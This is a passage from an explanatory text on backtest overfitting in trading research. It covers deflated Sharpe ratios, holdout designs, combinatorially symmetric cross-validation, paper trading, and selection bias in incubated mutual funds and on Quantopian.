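An investor without a reliable count of trials can calculate how many would make the result unconvincing. The strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years has a DSR above 0.95 only if the researcher tried no more than eleven independent variants. If the seller describes a strategy with four adjustable settings, it is hard to believe that the researcher tried so few.

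### Trials that resemble each other

Most searches consist of variants on a few ideas, and similar variants tend to do well by chance on the same data. Bailey and colleagues tested 8,800 variants of a strategy on a random walk, and the best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27 over about four years. If the variants had been independent, the expected best would have been 1.92. About 100 independent trials would produce a best ratio of 1.27 on average.

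Researchers call this smaller figure the effective number of trials. López de Prado and Lewis estimate it by grouping trials whose returns move together, using a program that also determines the number of groups. Each group counts as one trial. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) used this method to reduce 2,304 trials to nine. Its strategy had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.09 over 179 months, the benchmark was 0.11, and the DSR was 0.40. With the same spread and all 2,304 trials counted separately, the DSR would have been below 0.02. This strategy fails under either count, but the choice of count could determine whether a better one passes.

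The Sharpe ratios of similar trials also lie closer together. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) describes how using the full count of trials makes the benchmark too high, while the narrower spread lowers it. In one simple case, the two effects cancel exactly. Suppose 100 worthless strategies are tested over five years, and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. Compared with uncorrelated trials, the expected best Sharpe ratio falls from 1.13 to 0.80, and the measured spread falls from 0.447 to 0.316. The multiplier for the full count of 100 is 2.53, so the benchmark is 2.53 × 0.316 = 0.80, which matches the expected best.

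Combining that measured spread with an effective number of trials corrects for the similarity twice. A common formula for the effective number is N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × average correlation), which here gives about two. The benchmark would then drop below 0.2, and almost any winning strategy would pass.

The count and the spread should therefore describe the same set of trials. The South African study did this by combining the strategies in each group and measuring the spread across the nine groups. *Can a search hold its own bar?* uses the full count because adding near-copies of a strategy could otherwise lower the search's benchmark.

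### Estimating the spread

Sometimes the spread is unknown because the researcher did not calculate a Sharpe ratio for every trial. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* had this problem because most of its recorded trials measured a model's predictive performance, so it used the theoretical spread for worthless strategies, which is close to 1/√y. With 545 trials and only 139 days of data, this gave a benchmark of 0.26 per day, or about 4 per year. Hardly any real strategy could pass that, which suggests that 139 days are too few to judge the winner of such a large search.

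A measured spread can also be too wide. If some trials are truly profitable and others consistently lose money, their Sharpe ratios differ for reasons other than luck, but the DSR formula treats the whole spread as luck and raises the benchmark. In the example with 100 trials, luck alone would produce a spread of about 0.447. A measured spread of 0.60 suggests that some trials really are better than others, yet it lowers the DSR from 0.79 to 0.48.

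López de Prado and Lewis defend using the measured spread of Sharpe ratios, arguing that real returns do not follow a bell curve. But in the example, skewness and kurtosis widen the margin of error by only 3%. Unless a strategy's returns depend strongly on its earlier returns, a spread far above 1/√y is more likely to reflect real differences between strategies, which makes 1/√y the better measure of luck.

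### Reading a DSR correctly

*Machine Learning Enhanced Multi-Factor Quantitative Trading* (2025) reports a Sharpe ratio of 1.63 on Chinese shares and a DSR of 0.978, which it interprets as a 97.8% probability that the true ratio is above zero. That interpretation is wrong. The DSR also appears to be miscalculated, because the paper's reported benchmark of 0.93 and 756 daily returns give a value of about 0.88.

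The right discount depends on the pool of candidates a strategy came from, and so does the probability that the strategy is good. Suppose a test passes 5% of worthless strategies and half of the good ones. If 10 in every 100 candidates are good, five good strategies and 4.5 worthless ones pass on average, so a strategy that passes has about a 53% chance of being good. If only one in 100 is good, the chance is about 9%.

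*How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, a 2025 revision of these methods by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this confusion among five common errors. The other four are assuming that returns follow a bell curve, ignoring statistical significance and how long a record is needed, ignoring the test's power to detect a good strategy, and failing to adjust for the number of trials. The paper also adds a Bayesian false discovery rate, which combines the test result with an assumption about how common good strategies are. This rate answers the investor's actual question, but someone has to supply the assumption, and a seller and a buyer may choose very different figures.

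The same team turned the list into a proposed reporting standard in *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (2026). *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (2026), a related paper by López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, works out the margin of error of a Sharpe ratio when volatile days cluster, as they do in most markets.

A DSR of 0.79 means 79% confidence that the strategy's true Sharpe ratio is above 1.13, not a 21% chance that the result is luck. The best of 100 worthless strategies would reach a ratio of 1.5 over five years in only about 4% of searches, or 5% after allowing for skewness and kurtosis. The DSR looks worse than those figures because its threshold is 1.13 rather than zero, and a strategy with a true ratio below 1.13 can still be well worth funding.

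### What ratio to expect from the winner

An investor deciding how much money to commit needs an estimate of the winner's true ratio. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, does not recommend estimating it by subtracting the expected best from the measured ratio, which would give 0.37 in the example. Pav compared this estimate with eight others in simulations where the true ratios were known.

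Pav prefers the James–Stein estimate, which moves the winner's ratio towards the average of all the trials. It shrinks the ratio in the same way as Chen and Zimmermann's formula, but estimates the pool's spread from the trials themselves:

estimate = average of all trials + s × (winner's ratio − average of all trials)

Here s is roughly 1 − (variance that luck would produce) / (variance of the measured Sharpe ratios), or zero if that is negative.

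If the 100 trials in the example average zero and their measured spread is 0.447, luck explains the whole spread, and both s and the estimate for the winner are almost zero. If the spread is 0.60 instead, s is 0.45 and the estimate is about 0.68. The wider spread lowered the DSR, but it raises the James–Stein estimate because it is a sign that the researcher's ideas differ in quality.

Pav also simulated research teams that each present their best strategy, to see which estimate ranked those strategies most accurately. Over 60,000 simulations, the rank correlation with the true Sharpe ratios was 0.57 for the James–Stein estimate, 0.45 for subtracting the expected best, and 0.15 for the raw ratios. An investor who funds the team with the highest backtested Sharpe ratio is therefore choosing little better than at random.

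The James–Stein estimate's advantage shrinks when the trials are correlated. With correlations above 0.75, the raw ratio ranked the strategies most accurately, because luck affected all of a team's trials alike and so the highest score usually belonged to the best strategy. The James–Stein estimate also does less well when one good strategy stands among many bad ones. Pav's simulations assume normally distributed returns and constant true Sharpe ratios, so even a good estimate is only a starting point for predicting what a strategy will earn live.

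### Good strategies that fail the test

Any test strict enough to stop lucky strategies will also reject some good ones, and the DSR rejects more of them than its 0.95 standard suggests. With 100 independent worthless strategies tested over five years, the best one reaches a DSR of 0.95 in fewer than one search in 500, well below the 5% false positive rate that López de Prado and Lewis give for this standard. This happens because the formula uses the margin of error of a single strategy's Sharpe ratio, while the best Sharpe ratio of 100 varies much less from one search to the next.

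The extra strictness rejects more good strategies. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.0 is excellent, but over five years it would show the required 1.9 only about 2% of the time. A standard with an actual 5% chance of a false positive would require about 1.5, which the same strategy would reach about 13% of the time. Both probabilities are low because five years of data are not enough to pick out such a strategy from 100 trials.

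López de Prado and Lewis argue that investors should worry more about false positives than about missing good strategies, because a bad strategy loses money, while investors who miss a good one only forgo a gain. Fund managers share in the gains but not the losses, so they already have a strong incentive to avoid missing good strategies. This is a good argument for an outside investor who can choose from many other products. It is weaker for a firm judging its own research, which may have spent years on an idea and has few others.

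A low DSR therefore justifies refusing to fund a strategy on its backtest alone, but it does not show that the strategy is worthless. A high DSR is not conclusive either, since Gencay's planted leak scored a perfect 1.00.

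## Holding back data for a final test

An outside investor can seldom check the trial count used to calculate a deflated Sharpe ratio. A test on data that played no part in the search doesn't require that count. If a researcher tries 10,000 variants on one set of data and tests only the winner on another, the 9,999 rejected variants don't inflate the second result. But the researcher can't use the second set before that test, which leaves less data for finding a strategy.

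### Three ways to reserve data

The table compares three common methods for a researcher with ten years of daily prices. The lengths are typical choices, not fixed rules.

| Method | Data behind each choice | Data tested | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final holdout | 7 years | 3 years | One short test |
| Walk-forward testing | 4 years | 6 years | One sequence of market conditions |
| Cross-validation with gaps | about 8.8 years | 10 years | Some choices use later data |

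With a **final holdout**, the researcher chooses a strategy using the first seven years of data and runs it once on the last three. This protects against selection luck no matter how many strategies the researcher tried. However, the researcher can't use the most recent years, which are often the most relevant, to design the strategy. Three years is also short enough that a good strategy can easily look worthless.

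In **walk-forward testing**, the researcher chooses the best variant on years 1 to 4 and applies it to year 5, then chooses again on years 2 to 5 and applies that choice to year 6, and so on. Joining the six test years gives a record in which every choice used only earlier data. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) credits the method to Robert Pardo, who published it in 1992, and says it is still the industry standard. The method suits strategies that their owners will keep retuning, because it tests the retuning as well as the rules.

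Walk-forward testing never tests the strategy on the first four years, and it covers market conditions only in the order they happened. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (2022) argues that validating in a single market situation can easily lead to overfitting. The researcher can also rerun everything with a three-year window instead of a four-year one, and each rerun is another trial on the same six test years.

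In **cross-validation**, the researcher divides the data into blocks, such as ten one-year blocks, fits a model to nine of them, and tests it on the tenth, repeating this until every block has served as the test. This method uses the data most fully, but the standard version assumes that observations are independent, and market data near the edge of a block are related to data in the neighboring block.

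Suppose the model predicts returns over the next 20 trading days, and 2021 is the test year. A training example from late December 2020 then includes prices from January 2021, so the model is trained on some of the data meant to test it. Purging means deleting training examples that overlap with the test period.

An embargo removes a further stretch of training data just after the test block, because prices and signals there still reflect what happened during the test. If the test block is 2021, for example, a 200-day average calculated in January 2022 consists mostly of prices from the test block.

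These gaps usually remove little training data. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) removed five days on each side of the test block. With 21 days on each side, the researcher in the example would lose 42 of about 2,250 training days, or less than 2%. A gap of 200 days after the block, long enough that the moving average would no longer include any test days, would remove 9%.

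Testing several blocks of data at once, as in combinatorial purged cross-validation, leaves less data for training. This method fits a model for every possible choice of test blocks and joins the results into several complete simulated histories. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) used ten blocks and tested eight at a time, which gave 45 splits and 36 histories. Each model could train on only two blocks, about 3.5 years of data on average.

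The simulated histories are not independent evidence because they all cover the same years. Cross-validation also tests some models on data from before their training period, which no investor could have done. *Learning Financial Networks* therefore repeated some of its analyses with a single chronological split.

### How a holdout gets used up

A holdout is out-of-sample only as long as its results do not influence the choice of strategy. Suppose a researcher tests a strategy on a five-year holdout, dislikes the result, adjusts a parameter and tests again. If the researcher tries ten independent versions and all are worthless, the best one should still show a Sharpe ratio of about 0.7 on the holdout. The holdout has become in-sample data, and the researcher needs to correct for the number of trials as before.

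The holdout becomes even less reliable as a test when a researcher combines the results of several looks at it. Suppose the researcher tests 100 independent, worthless strategies with equal volatility on a five-year holdout and learns only whether each one made or lost money.

1. The researcher reverses every strategy that lost money, so that all 100 now show a profit.
2. Their holdout Sharpe ratios average about 0.36, which is the average size of a chance result over five years.
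3. The researcher puts equal amounts into all 100. The average return stays the same, but because the strategies are independent, the volatility falls to a tenth.
4. The combination has a Sharpe ratio of about 3.6 on the holdout and an expected ratio of zero on new data.

Picking the best of the same 100 strategies would have given only 1.13, so a deflated Sharpe ratio based on 100 trials would badly understate the luck in the combination.

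Published research contains simpler cases. FinMem is a trading agent built on a language model, and Xu and colleagues found that its developers chose the risk setting that had the highest return during the test period. The developers also ran five repeated trials and a significance test, but neither corrects for choosing the setting on the test data.

A researcher may know what happened in the holdout period without ever running a strategy on it. Anyone designing a strategy today knows that shares crashed in early 2020 and recovered quickly. A rule that buys after sharp falls will do well on a holdout containing that year, and the researcher may have thought of the rule for that reason. Other people's published results provide the same kind of information. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) raises but leaves open the question of whether analysts who study the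 same data should be penalised for each other's observations.

### Limiting what a holdout reveals

Computer scientists have designed holdouts that researchers can reuse many times. In the two best-known designs, a program or a trusted person keeps the data and gives the researcher only limited answers.

*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to reuse holdout data. For each idea, a program compares the average result on the training data with that on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, which the researcher already knew. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout figure with a random error added.

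Suppose the threshold for "far apart" is about 5 percentage points a year. If a strategy earned 8% in training and 6% on the holdout, the program reports 8%. If it earned 15% in training and 1% on the holdout, the program might report 2%. The program also varies the threshold randomly so that the researcher cannot work out the exact holdout result from borderline cases.

Only answers of the second kind count against a fixed budget, and the holdout can't be used once the budget runs out. A researcher whose ideas mostly hold up can therefore ask many questions. The randomness limits the influence of any single observation on the answers, which makes it hard to fit a strategy to chance patterns in the holdout.

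Blum and Hardt (2015) designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions in which contestants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on hidden data. The Ladder announces a new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of a set step, only if it beats the contestant's previous best by that step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a step of 0.2 and a previous best of 0.6, a result of 0.7 appears as 0.6 and a result of 0.85 appears as 0.8.

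This would largely defeat the trick with 100 worthless strategies. In a random sequence of 100 scores, only about five set a new record, and requiring each record to beat the last by a minimum step reduces that number further. For most of the others, the researcher would not learn whether the strategy made or lost money.

Both designs have limits in trading. Their guarantees assume independent observations from an unchanging source, but markets change and volatile days cluster. The random errors and minimum steps also have to be large when the holdout is small, and five years contain only about 1,250 daily returns. Most importantly, researchers must not be able to get the holdout data elsewhere, which a firm can ensure for its own trading records but not for public data such as the history of the S&P 500.

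### The case against holdouts

*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) argues that holdouts are unreliable for backtests even when researchers use them honestly. Two of its objections are that researchers have probably already used any public data and that they know roughly how markets behaved in the held-out years.

They also object to the small samples, citing advice against using a holdout with fewer than 1,000 observations, which is about 20 years for a strategy that trades weekly. A different choice of holdout years may give a different result. Holding back the latest years means designing the strategy without the most representative data, while holding back the earliest means testing it on the least representative data.

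Their last objection, that a holdout ignores the number of trials, is too broad. When a researcher tests only the winning strategy on untouched data, the size of the earlier search does not bias the result. Nagy chose a moving-average rule from 4,619 variants, and its losses on his five-year holdout would have been just as informative if he had tried ten. A large search does make the winner more likely to be worthless, and an investor should consider that before looking at the holdout result. The objection applies fully once the researcher tests several candidates on the holdout, or tries another after the first one fails.

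The objection about sample size is harder to answer. One holdout gives one noisy result, which is weak evidence of whether the selection process would have worked on other data.

### Testing every half against the other half

Bailey and colleagues propose an alternative, combinatorially symmetric cross-validation (CSCV). It needs the returns of every trial on the same dates, but not the trading rules.

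1. Put the returns in a table, with one column per trial and one row per date.
2. Cut the table into an even number of blocks, S, each covering an equal run of consecutive dates.
3. Form every possible split that puts half the blocks in-sample and the other half out-of-sample. Four blocks give six splits, and 16 blocks give 12,870.
4. In each split, pick the trial with the best in-sample Sharpe ratio, or the best score on another chosen measure.
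5. Rank that winner among all the trials on the out-of-sample half.
6. Count the splits in which the winner ranks in the bottom half. Their share of all the splits is the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO).

Here is a made-up example with three versions of the moving-average rule and four blocks. The figures are returns above the risk-free rate, in percentage points.

| Rule | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D |
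|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-day | 7 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 100-day | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 200-day | −2 | −2 | 2 | 6 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, the score for a half is the sum of its two returns, not a Sharpe ratio.

| In-sample blocks | Winner and its score | Out-of-sample blocks | Winner's score there | Winner's rank there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 50-day, 10 | C, D | −2 | Third |
| A, C | 100-day, 6 | B, D | 6 | First |
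| A, D | 50-day, 7 | B, C | 1 | Second |
| B, C | 100-day, 10 | A, D | 2 | Third |
| B, D | 100-day, 6 | A, C | 6 | First |
| C, D | 200-day, 8 | A, B | −4 | Third |

The winner comes last in three of the six splits, so the PBO is 50%. The winner also loses money out of sample in two splits, so what Bailey and colleagues call the probability of loss is 33%.

The second-place result is a borderline case. Bailey and colleagues divide the winner's rank, counted from the worst, by the number of trials plus one, and convert this fraction, ω, into a logit, ln(ω ÷ (1 − ω)). The logit is negative for ranks in the bottom half. Second place out of three gives ω = 0.5 and a logit of exactly zero. Gencay counts a logit of zero as overfitting, which would raise the PBO in the example to 4 ÷ 6, or 67%. How a zero is counted hardly matters when there are hundreds of trials.

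Bailey and colleagues recommend dividing the data into 16 blocks in most cases. With four years of daily data, each block covers about three months, which is long enough to preserve most short-term patterns. They also advise using twice as much data as the researcher used to choose the strategy, because only half the record is available for choosing a strategy in each split.

CSCV uses every observation for both training and testing, but the splits are far from independent. With 16 blocks, two randomly chosen test halves share four of their eight blocks on average. Bailey and colleagues calculate a margin of error of less than one percentage point for the PBO by treating the 12,870 results as independent. This margin is much too small, because the results all come from the same few years of data. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* likewise criticises the method for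 neglecting the high correlation between its out-of-sample sets.

### What counts as a high PBO

If all the trials are worthless and their in-sample results don't predict their out-of-sample results, the in-sample winner is equally likely to take any rank out of sample, so the expected probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is 50%. A PBO near 50% means that picking the in-sample winner was about as good as picking a trial at random.

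Bailey and colleagues illustrate this with the 8,800 variants they tested on a random walk. The PBO was 55%, and the winner lost money in about 53% of the out-of-sample halves. They then built a second price series with a real pattern by raising returns on the first five trading days of each month by a quarter of a standard deviation. The best variant had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54, not much higher than the 1.27 on the random walk, but the PBO fell to 13%.

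They mention 5% as a customary limit above which to reject a strategy. This limit is strict, since the best variant on the second series would have failed it even though the pattern there was real. They also report a PBO of about 4% for a real investment strategy.

Bailey and colleagues also plot each winner's in-sample Sharpe ratio against its out-of-sample ratio. The line usually slopes downwards, and they conclude that overfitting to the past damages future performance. Part of the slope arises because a strategy's results in the two halves must add up to a fixed total. In the example above, the 100-day rule earned 12 points over the four blocks, so when it earned 10 in one half, it earned only 2 in the other. Any fixed strategy, even a good one, would show the same trade-off. The slope is therefore not evidence that a higher backtested ratio leads to lower returns on new data.

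### Comparisons on synthetic data

Researchers compare these methods on artificial data because nobody knows which strategies are truly good on real prices. Bailey and colleagues combined one strategy of known quality with 99 or 199 worthless ones and calculated the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO).

| Sharpe ratio of the added strategy | 100 trials, 1,000 days | 200 trials, 1,000 days | 100 trials, 2,000 days |
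|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| 1 | 0.7–0.8 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.4–0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2–0.3 | 0–0.04 |

The PBO correctly falls with a better strategy or more data and rises with more trials. But its values are too high, because Bailey and colleagues shifted each worthless series until its Sharpe ratio over the whole period was exactly zero. When one of these series won in the in-sample half, it therefore had to do badly in the other half.

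Without that adjustment, the expected PBO in the top row would be about 0.5 instead of 1. For a strategy with a ratio of 1 among 99 worthless ones over 1,000 days, it would be about 0.44 instead of 0.7 to 0.8. The good strategy would rank first in the in-sample half only about 15% of the time, and otherwise the choice would be due to luck. Four years of data are hardly enough to distinguish this search by its PBO from one with no good strategy.

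*Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, CRAN's guide to a free software package that calculates the PBO, uses the same adjustment in a worked example with 100 random series of 2,400 days. The resulting PBO is exactly 1, whereas a user who runs the package on ordinary random data should expect a figure near 0.5.

Bailey and colleagues also checked the PBO against two other calculations of how often the winner would fall below the median. CSCV was off by 2.1 percentage points on average and 9.9 at most compared with the more accurate calculation, and was nearly always too high. But both calculations used data with the same adjustment, so the comparison could not show the adjustment's effect. The agreement shows that CSCV measures what happens between two halves of such data, not what would happen on new data.

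In *Backtest Overfitting in the Machine Learning Era*, Arian, Norouzi and Seco (2024) compared four ways of reserving data. They applied ordinary cross-validation, purged cross-validation, combinatorial purged cross-validation and walk-forward testing to artificial prices with changing volatility, sudden jumps and shifts between market regimes. The combinatorial method did best, with a lower PBO and better deflated Sharpe ratio results. Walk-forward testing was weaker at preventing false discoveries, and its results varied more over time.

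This is good evidence that a single walk-forward test gives a noisy result, but weaker evidence about which method best predicts live performance. The PBO and the deflated Sharpe ratio are estimates, and the PBO is calculated from the same kind of recombined blocks as the winning method uses. In artificial markets with recurring regimes, later data are also a fair guide to earlier periods. Walk-forward testing has its main advantage when a market changes permanently, because it never trains a model on data from after the test period.

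In *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, Nikolopoulos (2026) tests a firm's complete research workflow, from the search to the walk-forward test, by running it on unpredictable artificial prices. He rejects the workflow if it still produces statistically significant walk-forward results. If it passes, he measures how far the optimised in-sample result exceeds the result on separate walk-forward data, allowing for the effective number of trials.

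An audit like this can catch a leak or a reused test period that an estimate of the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) would miss. It works best for automated searches, because a computer can repeat the search on new data but cannot repeat the judgement of a researcher who remembers how markets moved in 2020.

### What a PBO leaves out

A PBO measures rank, not profit. If a large trading cost took 6 points off every return in the moving-average example, all the ranks would stay the same and the PBO would still be 50%, but the winner would then lose money out of sample in all six splits. If several strategies are similarly good, the winner's rank is mostly luck and the PBO is high, even though any of them might be worth funding.

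The result also depends on which trials the researcher includes. If the example also had three hopeless rules, each losing 10 points in every block, the original rules would always take the top three of the six places. The in-sample winner would then always be in the top half, and the PBO would drop from 50% to zero although nothing about the winner had changed. Bailey and colleagues warn against both adding hopeless trials and hiding failed ones, which also distorts the ranks. Gencay's system guards against hidden trials by requiring the table to have as many columns as the log has trials.

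When a search improves a strategy step by step, Bailey and colleagues advise including only the final version in combinatorially symmetric cross-validation (CSCV), because the intermediate steps were never serious candidates. But if the researcher tuned that version on the whole record, the tuning has already used both halves of every split. CSCV repeats only the choice between finished versions, so it does not account for the tuning that produced them. To include that tuning in the test, the researcher would have to repeat it separately on each in-sample half.

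Like the deflated Sharpe ratio, the PBO cannot detect look-ahead. The leaking strategy that Gencay planted would perform best in both halves of nearly every split and produce a PBO close to zero. A strategy can also fail in live trading despite a low PBO if the market changes after the record ends.

Bailey and colleagues call searching for the strategy with the lowest PBO a gross misuse, because the PBO then becomes another score to overfit. The PBO evaluates the process used to choose a strategy, while a holdout tests the chosen strategy. A firm with enough data can do both by calculating the PBO on the design data and then testing the chosen strategy once on a holdout excluded from CSCV.

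## Paper trading and small trials with real money

A forward test runs a strategy on prices that did not exist when its author fixed the rules, either through paper trading or with a small amount of real money. This avoids a weakness of holdout tests, which is that the researcher may remember what happened during the holdout period. Both kinds of forward test are slow, because collecting a year of results takes a year.

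### Fixing the rules and waiting

Quantopian, the crowd-sourced trading platform, required at least six months of out-of-sample data before it would put money into an algorithm, according to Wiecki, its lead data scientist. He called the number "rather arbitrary". The terms of use barred staff from reading users' code, but staff could see when a user had last edited it. They judged each algorithm by rerunning the unchanged code on data from after that date, as in the company's study of 888 algorithms.

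A rerun of this kind rules out fitting but not look-ahead, because the program still reads a historical file and could use data from after the simulated trade. Paper trading in real time rules out both, because the later data doesn't exist yet.

Paper trading also tests the software that will handle real money. According to a tutorial from the broker Interactive Brokers, moving from paper to live trading only requires changing a port number from 7497 to 7496, so the same code then sends real orders. Weeks of paper trading can therefore expose a dropped data connection, a clock set to the wrong time zone or a program that crashes on a public holiday.

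After the trial, the operator should run the backtest over the same dates and compare the two lists of trades. QuantConnect (2020), a rival of Quantopian, ran a trading contest in which it asked entrants for agreement between the two lists as well as good results. Every mismatch has a traceable cause, such as a late price or a figure that the data supplier later corrected, so the comparison is useful after a few dozen trades.

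Paper trading depends on an accurate log. For *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling*, Kamat (2026) recorded the live prices of cryptocurrency tokens that a trading program had declined to buy. An earlier version of the paper described a fixed sampling schedule that followed each token for 8.6 days. In October 2026 Kamat corrected the description, reporting that the software had sampled every ten minutes, stopped after at most one day, and dropped a token's earlier record whenever the program rejected that token again.

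### What simulated orders leave out

Kamat also points out that a real order might have earned a different return from the one implied by observed prices, because the order might have moved the price or gone unfilled. A simple paper-trading program, like a backtest that uses only prices, may record a purchase when a real order would have been too far back in the queue to fill, or a short sale of shares that no broker has to lend.

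Real money also changes how people behave. An operator who calmly watches a simulated loss may switch the strategy off when the loss is real, often after the worst has passed. In *Keeping up with Quantopian's John Fawcett*, a late 2017 interview, Quantopian's chief executive said of its automated selection of algorithms that "we're not going to manually override the process". He said that if the team disliked the resulting portfolio, they would find the cause and change the process.

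Changing the process is better discipline than overriding single trades, but it creates a new strategy. Results from before the change don't count toward the new strategy's forward record, and each change prompted by a bad month adds to the number of strategies tried.

Trading a small amount of real money exposes all these problems and lets the operator measure trading costs precisely. Suppose a backtest assumed a cost of 0.10% per trade and the true cost is 0.20%. The operator compares each real trade's price with the price the simulation assumed, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5%. After 400 independent trades, the standard error of the average difference is 0.5% ÷ √400, or 0.025%, so the extra cost of 0.10% is four times the standard error.

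The same error is very hard to detect in the returns. If the strategy trades 12 times its capital in a year, the extra cost lowers its annual return by 1.2 percentage points. With annual volatility of, say, 10%, detecting that shortfall at a t-statistic of 2 would take about 280 years.

### Small orders and large ones

A trial with little money measures trading costs only for small orders. Suppose a strategy earns 4% a year before market impact, again trades 12 times its capital in a year, and places orders worth 5% of its capital in shares with a daily trading volume of $50 million. Suppose also that market impact follows the square-root rule, that an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by 0.1%, and that the investor pays that move on each trade.

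| Capital | Size of each order | Share of daily volume | Impact per trade | Impact per year | Return left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $5,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| $10 million | $500,000 | 1% | 0.10% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| $100 million | $5 million | 10% | 0.32% | 3.8% | 0.2% |

With the same rules and skill, the $100,000 trial would succeed but the $100 million fund would earn almost nothing. Spreading the money over more stocks reduces the market impact but may weaken the strategy. Responding to Quantopian's 2020 announcement of a change in company strategy, one user complained that its contest, which simulated $10 million portfolios, had "watered down" entrants' signals by forcing them to hold so many stocks.

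A small trial can also make a good strategy for a large fund look bad. A user in the forum thread *Live Trading Suspension* wrote that some strategies exploit thinly traded stocks and cannot take much money, while others work only in large portfolios with very low trading costs. A minimum commission of $1 is 0.2% of a $500 order but trivial on a $50,000 one.

The practical solution is to increase the amount invested in steps and measure the trading cost at each step. In May 2019, Quantopian said it was increasing its exposure gradually and monitoring the market impact.

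### How little six months can prove

Measuring the edge itself takes much longer. At a true Sharpe ratio of 1, the expected t-statistic after six months is 1 × √0.5, or about 0.7. The table gives the chances for several true ratios, assuming normally distributed returns.

| True Sharpe ratio | Expected t-statistic after six months | Chance of earning less than government bills | Chance of a t-statistic above 2 |
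|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 36% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 24% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 8% | 28% |
| 3 | 2.12 | 2% | 55% |

Suppose an investor thinks a strategy is equally likely to be worthless or to have a true ratio of 1, and the trial produces a measured ratio of 1. A good strategy is only 1.28 times as likely as a worthless one to produce that result, so the investor's confidence that the strategy is good should rise from 50% to 56%. Four years of the same performance would raise it to 88%.

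Gross failure is easier to detect. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 3 should almost never trail government bills over six months. If a strategy with a backtested ratio of 3 does trail them, that is strong evidence against the backtested figure, though not against a true ratio of 0.5. Volatility also takes little time to estimate. If a strategy should have a volatility of 10% and its daily returns have a kurtosis of 6, six months of data will usually give an estimate between 8% and 12%. An estimate of 15% means something is wrong with the program, the position sizes or the risk model.

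A strategy that makes thousands of trades a day can produce statistically significant results much sooner. For independent trades, the expected t-statistic is the average profit per trade, divided by the standard deviation of profit per trade, times the square root of the number of trades. If the average is a hundredth of the standard deviation, reaching a t-statistic of 2 takes 40,000 trades, or 20 trading days at 2,000 trades a day. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and 240 trades a year has a much larger average profit per trade, about 0.065 standard deviations, but needs four years to reach the same t-statistic.

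Fast trades are rarely independent, since many may be the same bet repeated within an hour, so the time required will be longer than 20 days. A month also covers only one kind of market. Paper trading is least reliable for fast strategies, because their profit per trade is small and depends heavily on queue position. A short trial with real money is therefore very useful for a fast strategy, while for one that trades monthly it mainly tests whether the trading system works.

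### Choosing which live record to show

Selection can also inflate a live record, even when every trade in it was real. Fund companies sometimes use a practice called incubation, in which they start several mutual funds privately with their own money, run them for a few years, and open only some of them to the public. Evans (2010) found in *Mutual Fund Incubation* that funds in incubation beat other funds by 3.5% after adjustment for risk. Once the funds opened to the public, they attracted more money than other funds, but the outperformance disappeared.

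*Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns*, from the Darden School of Business, reports that fund companies had incubated almost a quarter of the new funds in Evans's data, which ran from 1996 to 2005. One firm started about a dozen funds, one of which returned 30%. That fund took in more than $2 billion from the public and then had mediocre returns. Among twelve funds whose managers have no skill and whose returns are independent, the best should have a Sharpe ratio of nearly 1 over three years.

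Luck may not explain the whole reversal. Gibson and Finke (2014), in *Investor preference for skewness and the incubation of mutual funds*, note that companies can give incubated funds preferential treatment. A law review article, *Star Creation*, adds that some companies give the funds subsidies that end after the public launch. The funds in Gibson and Finke's sample also grew, from an average of about $18 million during incubation to $89 million afterwards, and larger funds have higher market impact costs.

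Companies also release incubated funds that have underperformed. Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, identified 817 incubated funds among 3,610 American share funds between 1999 and 2014, and 43% of the 817 had underperformed during incubation. Companies tended to release these weaker funds when investors were putting a lot of money into funds of the same type. They released strong performers sooner, which Shirley and Stark interpret as an attempt to launch before a lucky fund's returns fell back to average.

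Choosing when to end a trial can bias the result even when there is only one fund. If the owner of a worthless strategy checks its t-statistic every month for two years and stops as soon as it passes 2, the strategy will appear to succeed about 12% of the time. With a single check at the end of the two years, it would appear to succeed about 2% of the time.

According to Shirley and Stark, US rules allow companies to advertise a fund's incubation record without disclosing the funds they discontinued. Investors can protect themselves by ignoring a fund's returns from before its public launch. Evans found that filtering funds by age, or by the date they received a ticker symbol, removed the bias, but excluding small funds did not. An investor considering a private strategy should ask how many others the firm tried at the same time and see all the results.

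### Quantopian's fund and its closure

Quantopian had the same selection problem on a much larger scale. Wiecki writes that the company found its first algorithms by analysing thousands. Among every 1,000 worthless algorithms, about 240 would show a Sharpe ratio above 1 over six months of new data, and the best should reach about 4.6 if the algorithms were independent. Waiting for six months of new data prevented authors from fitting their algorithms to the test period, but choosing the best performers over those months would still have favoured lucky algorithms. Authors could also restart the waiting period by editing an algorithm that was doing badly, so those left unedited may have been luckier than average.

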